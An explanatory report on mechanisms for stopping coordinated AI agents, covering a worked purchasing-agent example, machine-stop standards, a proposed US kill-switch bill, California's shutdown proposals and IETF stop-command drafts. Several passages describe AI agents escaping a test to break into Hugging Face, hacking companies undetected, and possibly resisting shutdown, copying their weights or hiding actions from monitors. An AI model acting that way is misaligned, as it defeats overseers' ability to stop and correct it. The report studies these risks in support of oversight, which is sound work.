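# Standard Shutdown and Constraint Interfaces for Coordinated AI Agents

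## What it takes to stop a group of cooperating AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools such as browsers, code or payment accounts. Several agents that divide a task, pass messages or start one another form a coordinated agent system, often running on machines with different owners. Shutdown and constraint interfaces let people stop such a system or limit what it does. Some are messages that order agents to stop. Others act on things the agents depend on, such as the passwords they use for outside services, the companies that run their models, or the chips those models run on. The subject draws on computer security, administrative law and machine safety, where engineers have long classified the ways of stopping a motor.

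Most work on AI safety has focused on single systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves a gap, because a group of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. In its example of a financial report, agent A hands the search for company filings to agent B, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to find trends, and A writes the summary. A group can also behave harmfully in ways that nobody could have predicted from tests of each agent, and when many agents are involved it is hard to tell which one, or whose, was responsible. The paper is concerned with much larger future networks, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already sells a research tool with the same basic arrangement, in which a lead agent plans an inquiry and starts several others to search in parallel.

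### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer surrounds it with ordinary software. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes how the two interact. The software sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies details, such as a search term or a file to change. The model "never runs anything on its own", so the software runs the tool and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software ends it for another reason, such as a length limit.

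The software also holds the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent use an account or service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, concludes that a model's reasons for continuing to run have no effect unless some program acts on them. That program is conventional software, so its operator can end the process, cut the network connection or ask a service to cancel the credential (revocation). All of these work whatever the model writes.

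Small halts of this kind are common in working systems. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that hands each step of a plan to a separate child agent. Every child has a time limit of at most 60 seconds, and a routine checks twice a second and ends any child that has overrun. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which a sub-agent's task can end in four ways, only one of which the model chooses. The surrounding code also blocks new assignments after a deadline and cuts off any wait at 30 minutes.

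The principle has limits. Some tools run on the developer's side. Anthropic, for example, carries out web searches and code execution on its own servers, sometimes many in a row, before returning anything to the customer's software, so the customer has no natural point at which to step in. An agent that can write and run code may also get hold of programs and credentials that nobody meant it to have, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez therefore wants stops to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around. Ordinary software faults can also keep agents running, even when no model is resisting a stop. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, among the recognised types of fault, endless loops and "termination failure", in which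 agents carry on after a valid condition for stopping has been met.

### A purchasing agent and its three helpers

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses a purchasing agent to keep its surgeries stocked with gloves and masks. This agent is an orchestrator, meaning it hands out parts of a task to other agents, and it runs on the clinics' account with a cloud company. It has three sub-agents. A sourcing agent on the same cloud compares prices. An ordering agent, which a procurement firm hosts on a second cloud, places orders and pays for them. A delivery agent on the stock manager's phone schedules deliveries for when someone is there to receive them. Together they use four outside services: a supplier marketplace, a payment company, a courier's booking system and an email provider.

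The system already involves many parties. The developer makes the model, operators (here, the clinics and the procurement firm) run the agents, and service providers are the companies behind the four services. The three agents in the clouds depend on the developer for inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, and cannot choose a next step without it. The phone instead runs a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer.

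Permission passes down through the same system. The stock manager has allowed the purchasing agent to spend €5,000 this month. The orchestrator passes €1,200 of that, for gloves only, to the ordering agent, which presents a token to the payment company. The delegation chain is the record of who gave each agent its task and the permission to do it. Without this record, the payment company can see that the token is valid but cannot tell whose instruction it came from, or which other tokens came from the same instruction. Chains can also grow while the system runs. In *AnovaX*, one type of child agent writes a new plan for part of its task and returns it to the orchestrator, which starts more agents. A counter tracks how many levels deep this goes.

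On Tuesday morning the stock manager notices that the system is buying ten times the gloves the clinics need, and shuts down the orchestrator. A good deal carries on:

- The ordering agent is halfway through its assignment on another company's server, and it has no need of the orchestrator until it has something to report. The delivery agent on the phone is in the same position. The sourcing agent stops only if it was running inside the orchestrator's own process.
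- The ordering agent has set up a repeat order for every Friday. This is an ordinary timed job, and it will run without any AI model at all.
- The payment token remains valid until the end of the month, for any program that holds it.
- The marketplace has passed this morning's order to a supplier, the courier has assigned a van, and the supplier has an e-mail promising more business.

Perez uses the phrase "blind spot of stop" for effects that no interruption anywhere in the system can undo. If an agent has placed an order with a supplier, for example, somebody has to cancel it, and the supplier may refuse.

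Stopping the coordinator does not necessarily stop the other agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide to designing such groups, warns that everything halts when a coordinator fails, but that warning is about reliability. Without a coordinator, the agents get no new work, though an agent on someone else's server may continue what it is already doing. The order of stopping matters too. In the design that *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes, the orchestrator keeps the list of active assignments and calls off workers it no longer needs. Stopping it first removes both the list and the usual way to call off the workers. The stock manager would have done better to have the orchestrator call off its sub-agents before ending it, provided the orchestrator could still be trusted. If it could not, someone needed a copy of the list elsewhere.

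Other designs have no orchestrator to stop. In what Anthropic calls the shared-state pattern, agents read from and write to a common store, act on what they find there, and carry on if any one of them drops out. Anthropic recommends the pattern to designers who want no single point of failure, but this also makes the group harder to shut down, because there is no single point at which an operator can stop it.

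A stop command is a signed message ordering an agent, or a named group of agents, to pause or end its work. The command's scope is the set of agents, accounts or models it covers. The stock manager's order covered one agent, but to end the glove-buying it needed to cover four agents, a timed job and a token, held by at least four parties.

### Pausing, ending, halting and constraining

The stock manager could pause the agents, end their sessions, halt them immediately, or constrain them. Paused agents take no new steps but keep their credentials and their place in the task. When a session ends, each agent finishes or reverses its current step before its process closes and its credentials expire. An immediate halt kills the agents' processes, whatever they are doing. A constraint lets the agents keep working but slows them down, gives them fewer tools, or limits them to read-only access to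 the marketplace, so that they can compare prices but not buy.

Machine safety offers a close parallel in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI-driven machines, summarises the standard's three stop categories. Category 0 is an uncontrolled stop made by cutting power immediately. Category 1 is a controlled stop, after which the power goes off. Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. An immediate halt resembles category 0, ending a session resembles category 1, and a pause resembles category 2. A constraint matches no category because the agents keep running. For an agent, "power" would have to mean inference and credentials together. Even then the parallel is imperfect, because a motor stops when its power is cut, but the clinics' Friday order goes through even if every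 agent has been shut down.

The right category depends on what the machine is doing. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore rejects a plain power cut and describes a controlled stop in which the robot keeps enough control to balance. The paper compares this to category 1 only tentatively, because it could not be verified when, or whether, the robot's own electronics finally remove the power.

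*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, uses the example of a machine lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Withdrawing the robot's authority to act and physically stopping it are separate decisions, and either could hurt the patient if it came halfway through the lift. Under the proposal, the robot first enters a restricted mode, then slows down, brings the patient to a supported position and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. Its power is cut immediately only if a hard safety limit is breached. The proposal has no trial results and gives no time budgets for the steps, but the distinction between withdrawing authority and stopping the machine carries over well to software. If the ordering agent's payment token is revoked between the order and the payment, the clinics owe money for gloves that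 they can no longer pay for through the system.

The aim in both cases is a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state, but it does not define that state. For the purchasing system, a safe state would mean at least that every order has a matching payment, no token is still valid, and no job is waiting on a timer.

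Machine engineers do not generally assume that a pause is the cautious choice. According to *Physical AI*, emergency stops under IEC 60204-1 must normally be category 0 or 1, both of which cut the power. An exception applies where keeping the power on prevents some further hazard and the equipment monitors that the machine stays still. A paused agent with live credentials can start spending again as soon as it receives a "resume" message. But an abrupt halt makes recovery harder. Under the equivalent American standard, according to the trade publication Control Design, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the machine's initial state. An agent killed mid-task likewise loses its place unless its operator has kept a record.

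### Escalator, process plant, railway, agents

Perez sorts the ways of stopping dangerous technology into four kinds, each with a typical case. The simplest is the escalator, where the danger is easy to see, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe. Even this can fail if no one is willing to act. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died.

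In a process plant, the order of shutdown also matters. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or in mid-reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. Engineers also decide beforehand which instrument readings will serve as triggers, meaning the evidence or measured thresholds that justify a stop.

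Railways have to coordinate stops because halting one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix explosive warning charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Software can apply the same rule with a token that expires unless someone renews it. A stopped train must also be kept from moving again. In 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire shut down the engine that supplied the air brakes, and the hand brakes alone could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

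Perez argues that agentic AI combines all these difficulties, and that control is split among firms, none of which can stop the whole system. He adds a new difficulty, that the system may recognise the stop mechanism and act to defeat it, though he grants that laboratory experiments show only that this is possible, not that it is common. The glove-buying case suggests how much trouble remains even when no agent resists. The stock manager currently has a switch suited to an escalator, but needs to stop the agents in the right sequence, as in a plant, and needs several companies to cooperate, as on a railway.

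### Where a stop can be applied

Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt a running agent system. Applied to the clinics, they look like this:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions already issued, and the phone's own model |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | Agents that can retry or find another route |
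| Servers running the agents' software | Operator or cloud company | Copies that someone can start elsewhere, and the phone |
| Servers running the model | Developer | Agent software still running, with requests in progress |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export rules cover only their purchase |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Orders and messages already sent, and perhaps damaged logs |

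The July 2026 incident led him to add a further site, the channel through which agents pass messages to one another.

Backers of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make large developers responsible for shutdown. Some researchers instead prefer message channels reserved for agents, narrow permissions for each agent, or chips that stop working unless someone renews their authorisation. Perez would require the ability to stop agents at several points in the system, backed by emergency orders to infrastructure providers. They disagree about whether any single point controls enough of a system, who can be trusted to order a stop, and how much damage a mistaken or abrupt stop would do.

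## A switch kept by the developer and used on government order

The main argument for giving the developer the switch is that hosted agents depend on the developer for inference at every step. The most capable models run on servers that a few companies control. Each company can refuse requests from one customer or from all of them. If a company refuses all requests, every agent that relies on its hosted models halts at its next step, regardless of who runs the agent or in which country.

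The developer can stop hosted agents without finding them first, because every one of them has to keep sending it requests. The stock manager at the dental clinics, by contrast, needed a list of every helper the purchasing agent had started, including those on other firms' machines. The method also works on an agent that ignores stop messages, because the agent still lacks the computing power to run a large model itself. Since the developer receives requests from all its customers, it is better placed than any one of them to notice that agents at several companies have started behaving in the same strange way.

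The small open-weight model on the stock manager's phone would keep running, and the Friday repeat order would continue. Supporters can accept this and still hold that the strongest agents are the most important to stop, and that most of them use hosted models.

Developers can already cut customers off. Supporters of legislation want the law to require developers to keep that ability working and to let the government order its use. A company that halts its best-selling model loses revenue and leaves its customers without service, so it has reasons to wait. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes a different commercial argument from Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He expects developers with good controls to release products faster and to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies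 have a motive to build good switches without a law, and the stronger reason for legislating is that they may be slow to use them. The same announcement cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a required shutdown capability, though this measures public support and not whether a switch would work.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect networks and essential services.

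A company is covered if it operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

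The sponsors speak of "developers", but the bill's definitions could also cover a firm that sells agents built on somebody else's model, if it earned enough from them. A model that its developer uses only in-house may fall outside the bill, because nobody makes it available to a third party. As cloud computing gets cheaper, the cost of the same training run could fall below the $100 million threshold, so a model could drop out of coverage without changing. California's existing law on advanced models avoids this problem by counting operations instead of dollars. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to fix such gaps.

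Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make a rule obliging covered companies to maintain four technical capabilities. Applied to the clinics' purchasing system, they would work roughly as follows:

| Capability in the bill | Effect on the clinics' agents |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | All three cloud agents halt at their next step, and so do every other customer's |
| Terminate user access | Much the same for customers, though the developer could go on running the model itself |
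| Suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" | Suspending the clinics' account halts the purchasing and sourcing agents, but not an ordering agent on the procurement firm's account |
| Shut down the technology | Presumably the widest stop, but the bill does not define it or explain how it differs from stopping inference |

The power to suspend a "use pattern" may be the most useful of these against coordinated agents. A group that spans several customers has no single account to suspend, but its members may share a recognisable behaviour, such as posting to the same message board or calling the same unusual tool. A developer that could block that pattern would stop the group without affecting other customers. But the bill does not define "use pattern", and a pattern defined too broadly would also block innocent customers. Either the company or the Secretary may identify an account or pattern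 for suspension if it poses a risk of a covered incident or breaks the law or the terms of service.

The bill also lists milder steps. When there is credible evidence of risk, a company might slow the model's output, limit customers' access to it or its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or suspend it. The company might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This last option is the bill's main protection for a hospital or power company that cannot do without its software. It would do less for the clinics if the fault lay in the purchasing agent's instructions, because an earlier model would follow the same instructions and keep buying gloves.

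The Secretary must consider both whether to require these graduated measures and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, but does not have to require the measures. The four capabilities are compulsory, so a final rule could require companies to keep a complete off-switch while leaving the graduated measures optional.

The timetable is also awkward, because companies could be required to have a switch three months before the government describes what a good one looks like. The rule on capabilities is due at 90 days, while the agency has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

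### The incidents that would permit an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The clearest case is unintended conduct, by the developer's or operator's standards, that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other grounds require no victims. One is a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

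Another is sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. Suppose an operator tells its agents to stop, and one of them disables the program that was about to end it. Even if no damage followed, the company would have 15 days from learning of the event to report it, and the Secretary could order a much wider stop on that ground. The clause does not say who must interfere, so on a literal reading it would also cover an employee or an outside hacker who blocked the instruction.

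The last category is the "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples are serious and include disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is involved, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining access to the model's own weights (its trained parameters). But they are only examples, and the general wording might also cover a purchasing agent that buys ten times too many gloves. The yearly rulemaking may not fix this, since it covers the definitions of companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

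All four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. The exclusion is sensible, because laboratories deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown and should not trigger a federal emergency whenever one does. But it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which the sponsors emphasise, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The environment was arguably no longer controlled once they were out, but one could also argue that the whole episode took place during structured testing, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to do so.

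Some supporters describe a broader power than the text contains. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, the credible-risk standard applies to the graduated measures that the Secretary might require companies to prepare, while the emergency power requires an incident that has already happened. Concealment and sabotage count as incidents, so the government could often act before anyone was hurt, but it could not use the emergency power just because a model was very dangerous.

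### From order to appeal

The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order could include any of the four capabilities, in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It would bind the covered company but not the cloud providers, payment firms or other services that the agents use.

As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. It would also have to notify operators and users, as far as it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Investigators could use the records to work out what went wrong, and the company could use the weights to restore the same model, even after a full shutdown. The notice to operators helps less in reaching a safe state, because the bill does not require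 it to arrive before the stop. The clinics might learn about the order only when a purchasing agent stops halfway through a payment.

The government would then check the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the order. The text does not require a company to rehearse a shutdown in advance or let an outsider test the mechanism, so a fault might not be discovered until an emergency.

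A company that objected could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would count as rejected. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one.

Breaking the general duties could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. A company just over the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the higher fine could be about 14 times its daily revenue. But a developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, and would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by switching the system off. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, and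 a judge's order to comply would probably matter more to such a large developer than the fine.

The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This leniency is ordinary for most paperwork duties, but a technical defect in a shutdown mechanism may be the very failure the law is supposed to prevent.

None of this is in force. Congress's official record lists H.R. 9917 only as introduced in July. Unless both chambers pass it in the weeks before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The change in membership may help them. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who has written much of his state's law on the subject, won a House seat in November and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic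 releases*, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### California's veto and its second thoughts

Wiener had tried something similar two years earlier. His California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* summarises it. It would also have introduced outside audits and clearer liability for harm. The legislature passed it over fierce industry opposition. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush the open-source community. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public".

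In 2025, California instead enacted SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that traded regulatory control for transparency. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, none of which requires developers to be able to shut anything down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

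Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to be effective. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models (the most advanced ones). An independent verification organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" whether the switch worked. California had created a legal framework for these outside assessors earlier that month. The order did not require any company to install a switch.

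Its preamble refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Slow detection would weaken any proposal of this kind, because although a developer can halt its model within moments of deciding to, the agents can act freely until somebody notices them.

### The November report

The agencies met their deadline, and Newsom presented their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's central proposal on shutdown is that every company should have a verified containment protocol for shutting down its models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

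The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would work with their cloud providers to draw up a containment protocol that would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The federal bill also covers access but does not mention training, autonomous agents or any role for cloud providers. Halting training matters because a model can misbehave before its release, when there are no customers to cut off. Cloud providers matter because they often own the machines and could stop a model if its developer's controls had failed. Disabling agents would deal with some of what survives a halt to inference, such as the software around the model, which otherwise keeps its credentials and waits for the service to come back.

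Companies would also have to test their shutdown plans before they were needed. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the podcast he hosts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin lists failures that companies would have to test for: the model might resist, it might copy its weights to another machine, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls. The switch itself creates this last danger, since anyone who can operate it can take a widely used service offline.

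These tests are the report's clearest advantage over the bill in Congress, but Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Their independence is also a concern. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. According to CalMatters, the report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them.

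The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a problem, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control before they could intervene. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its guidance.

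So California would allow an order earlier than the federal bill would, on evidence of a threat rather than after an incident, but only for worse cases. State law currently defines a catastrophe as around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the federal threshold is ten deaths or $100 million. Only California's version specifies when an order must end.

According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. A developer's switch therefore works only on agents built on its model that run where the developer, or a cloud company working with it, has control.

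The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers return on 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic called the report an encouraging step on issues like independent evaluation, but the part of its statement quoted by CalMatters does not mention the shutdown power. Wiblin explains that a California law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge the shutdown power in court.

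### Two times a government used a company's control

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had Anthropic take two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of use. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the department acted because of the models' advanced hacking abilities and relied on an export law, which the office considers an awkward tool.

This case is somewhat encouraging as a test of the developer's switch, because the government dealt with one company and did not have to trace the agents that customers had built on the two models. But there is no sign in the sponsors' account that any agent was resisting or that the models had escaped anyone's control. The government was ordering a company that could be expected to obey to withdraw a dangerous product, and it would be harder to stop a group of agents in the middle of an attack.

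The order relied on export rules, which control which foreign countries and people can obtain a technology, but it led to the systems being shut off altogether. A developer that cannot reliably identify the users it must exclude can be sure of complying only by excluding everyone. The federal bill would require the ability to suspend particular accounts, which could avoid a full shutdown, but only if the company knows who is behind each account.

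The sponsors say their bill addresses the problem this episode exposed. It would at least make companies maintain the technical means. But it may not have given the government a better legal route, because hacking ability is not a covered incident. Unless one of the models had also concealed something, interfered with a shutdown or pursued an unintended goal outside testing, the Secretary would have had no grounds for an emergency order, and Commerce might have used the export law again.

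A narrower order can restrict part of a system's operation and leave the rest running. On 11 November 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company, from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. A week later, its cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

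This was a constraint rather than a shutdown, and it closely resembles the federal bill's option of disabling one capability of a system. It was practical because one firm runs every car in the fleet. California's ban applied only within the state, but Waymo could choose to extend the pause to other states without asking thousands of owners to cooperate. A developer has similar control over the agents that call its model, and could in principle switch off web browsing or code execution for all of them while leaving the rest of the service running.

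The comparison with Waymo is weaker when a restriction has to be defined and enforced. A freeway is easy to define, and Waymo knows where its cars are. A ban on purchases would be much harder to enforce on a general-purpose model, because the developer may not be able to tell whether a customer's tool buys gloves or only looks up their price.

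## A common stop command passed from agent to agent

Cutting off a customer is a crude method because the developer can do it without knowing what that customer's agents are doing. In the clinics' case, the developer sees the ordering agent as a program on the procurement firm's account, perhaps alongside others that buy for other practices. Only a shared job connects the four agents, and the developer has no record of it. This is the argument for a stop command that follows the path along which a task was delegated. Whoever assigned the task could recall it from every agent that received part of it, whatever model the agent uses and whoever runs it, without stopping other work.

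Tomašev and colleagues call the underlying property interruptibility. They want a standard mechanism that lets authorised overseers safely stop a single action or an agent's entire run. For a group of agents, they would add a system that reliably tracks every sub-process an agent has started or handed to others. They also want procedures for resuming safely in case a stop was a mistake. Some automated monitors might also need permission to issue stops, because agents can act faster than people can respond.

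Their proposal assumes a controlled marketplace, separated from the open internet, where each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Agents that other agents create would need one too. The clinics' agents work on the open internet, which has no directory of these identities. There, every operator would have to install software that recognises the same command, and the command would have to identify its sender and the agents it covers.

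### What the command has to contain

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) contains the full text of such a command, as part of a design formally named the Artificial Intelligence Governance Control and Service Exchange Protocol (AIGCSEP). The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Howlett, an independent author, wrote it alone. It has no standing as a standard and expires on 10 December 2026 unless he renews it. It contains no test results, but its sample commands are useful because they show what a designer has to decide.

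| Field | Purpose | In Howlett's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Identifies who ordered the stop | A path, like a folder path on a computer, for a user, organisation or government body |
| Scope | Defines which agents must stop | Another path, which includes everything beneath it |
| Level | Sets how abrupt the stop is | 0 (suspend), 1 (terminate) or 2 (halt) |
| Reason | Helps people review the order | Free text, such as "policy violation detected" |
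| Expiry | Sets when the order lapses | A time, or nothing |
| Signature | Proves who sent the command and that nobody altered it | A code computed with a secret key |
| Acknowledgement | Tells the issuer that an agent has stopped | No field, though a shared log must record every stop |
| Resume | Lifts the order | A later signed command from the same or a higher authority |

The three levels correspond closely to pausing an agent, ending its session and halting it, with a few additions. A suspended agent queues whatever comes in. Termination cancels unsettled payments and either reverses unfinished transactions or marks them as interrupted. The operator may then restart the agent. A halt also prevents new agents from starting within the scope until someone with the right authority sends a resume command.

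That last provision would be useful at the other levels too. If the stock manager terminates only the ordering agent, the purchasing agent may detect the loss and request a replacement, as well-designed software often does. To prevent this, the termination order would need to either cover the purchasing agent too or forbid replacements.

None of the stop command's levels is a constraint. Tomašev and colleagues describe automatic "circuit breakers" that would start by charging fast-moving agents more for each transaction or limiting how often they can make requests, and would pause all non-essential activity only as the most severe step. In Howlett's design, an organisation could get a similar effect by publishing a stricter rule, such as a lower spending limit, but that would take a different kind of message. Adding a milder level to the stop command would be simpler.

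Howlett also describes a termination step by step. Monitoring software detects and records an unusually high number of transactions by an agent. The organisation signs a command, which goes to the handler (the software or person holding the agent's "leash key"). The handler suspends the short-lived key that the agent uses to call services, so the agent's next call fails. A separate store that holds the payment credentials blocks anything pending. Calls already in progress return an "interrupted" response, and payments that have settled stay settled. The system then logs the affected transactions and notifies the owner.

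At no point in this sequence does the AI model read the command, let alone decide whether to follow it. Howlett closes the control channel to AI processes altogether. His command therefore goes to the software attached to each agent, and the agents themselves do not pass it along. This has an obvious advantage over a stop message in an agent's ordinary inbox, which the model would interpret like any other text. (If an agent keeps going anyway, other services in his scheme would refuse to deal with it.)

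The expiry field is less well worked out. In one sample, a user suspends an agent at 20:15 and the order expires at 22:00, but the draft does not specify whether the agent then restarts automatically. An automatic restart would lack the approval from someone with authority that the rule on resuming seems to require, but without a restart the expiry time has no clear effect. An expiry time could still be useful, since a clinic could easily forget that it had suspended its appointment-booking agent. A safer rule might keep the agent paused when the order expires and send the issuer a reminder.

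The more serious omission is a way for agents to acknowledge the command. The sample commands have no serial number to quote in a reply and no deadline for replying. The shared log should eventually show which agents stopped, but someone who has just ordered a large group to stop needs to know quickly which ones have not. A useful reply would include the command's number, the agent's current state, any unfinished transactions, and the sub-agents the agent forwarded the command to. The issuer could use the list of sub-agents to trace the command down the delegation chain and find where it failed to get through.

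### Owning an agent and giving it work

Howlett arranges authority in nested levels, with governments above organisations, organisations above users and users above agents. An issuer may stop only what it governs. A company could suspend one agent or halt all of its agents, a family could suspend just the children's AI, and a regulator could halt every agent registered in its jurisdiction. Without such a rule, a rival glove supplier could halt the clinics' agents.

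Howlett's rule causes trouble when one party owns an agent and another gives it work. The procurement firm owns the ordering agent, so the clinics could not stop it, even while it was spending their money. They would have to ask the firm, or find an authority above both companies. The firm could stop its own agent, but if that agent was also buying for twenty other practices, all of them would lose their orders.

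A command could instead name the task. The clinics would cancel the glove order and everything done for it, and the ordering agent would drop that job and continue with its other twenty. The agent would only have to check that the command came from whoever gave it the job, or from someone further up the same delegation chain. It would then forward the command to any agent it had given part of the work. This would protect strangers from one another about as well as Howlett's rule does, because a rival supplier is not in the chain. Owners would still need their own stop command, since they might have to shut down a faulty agent across all its jobs at once.

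The ownership rule is awkward to check in one of Howlett's samples, where a US federal agency halts an entire company. The company's path does not begin with the agency's, so a recipient could not confirm the agency's authority by comparing the two names. The recipient would need a separate, trustworthy record of who governs whom.

### Stops inside one organisation

In *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, Larsson (2026) gives more attention to what should cause a stop. Larsson, who works at the Stockholm company Agentflow, submitted the design to the IETF in April as an individual draft. No working group had adopted it, and it was due to expire on 5 October. Each agent would carry a signed description that includes its permitted tools and spending limits, the agent or person it reports to, and the agents it supervises.

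AITLP treats any two of five warning signs from an agent within 60 seconds as an attack. The signs include calling a forbidden tool and using more than half of the session's budget within that window. The surrounding software must then suspend the agent without waiting for a person and reject every queued or in-progress request. The draft is inconsistent about a single sign, because one section requires suspension and a later one allows the agent to continue while it waits for a response.

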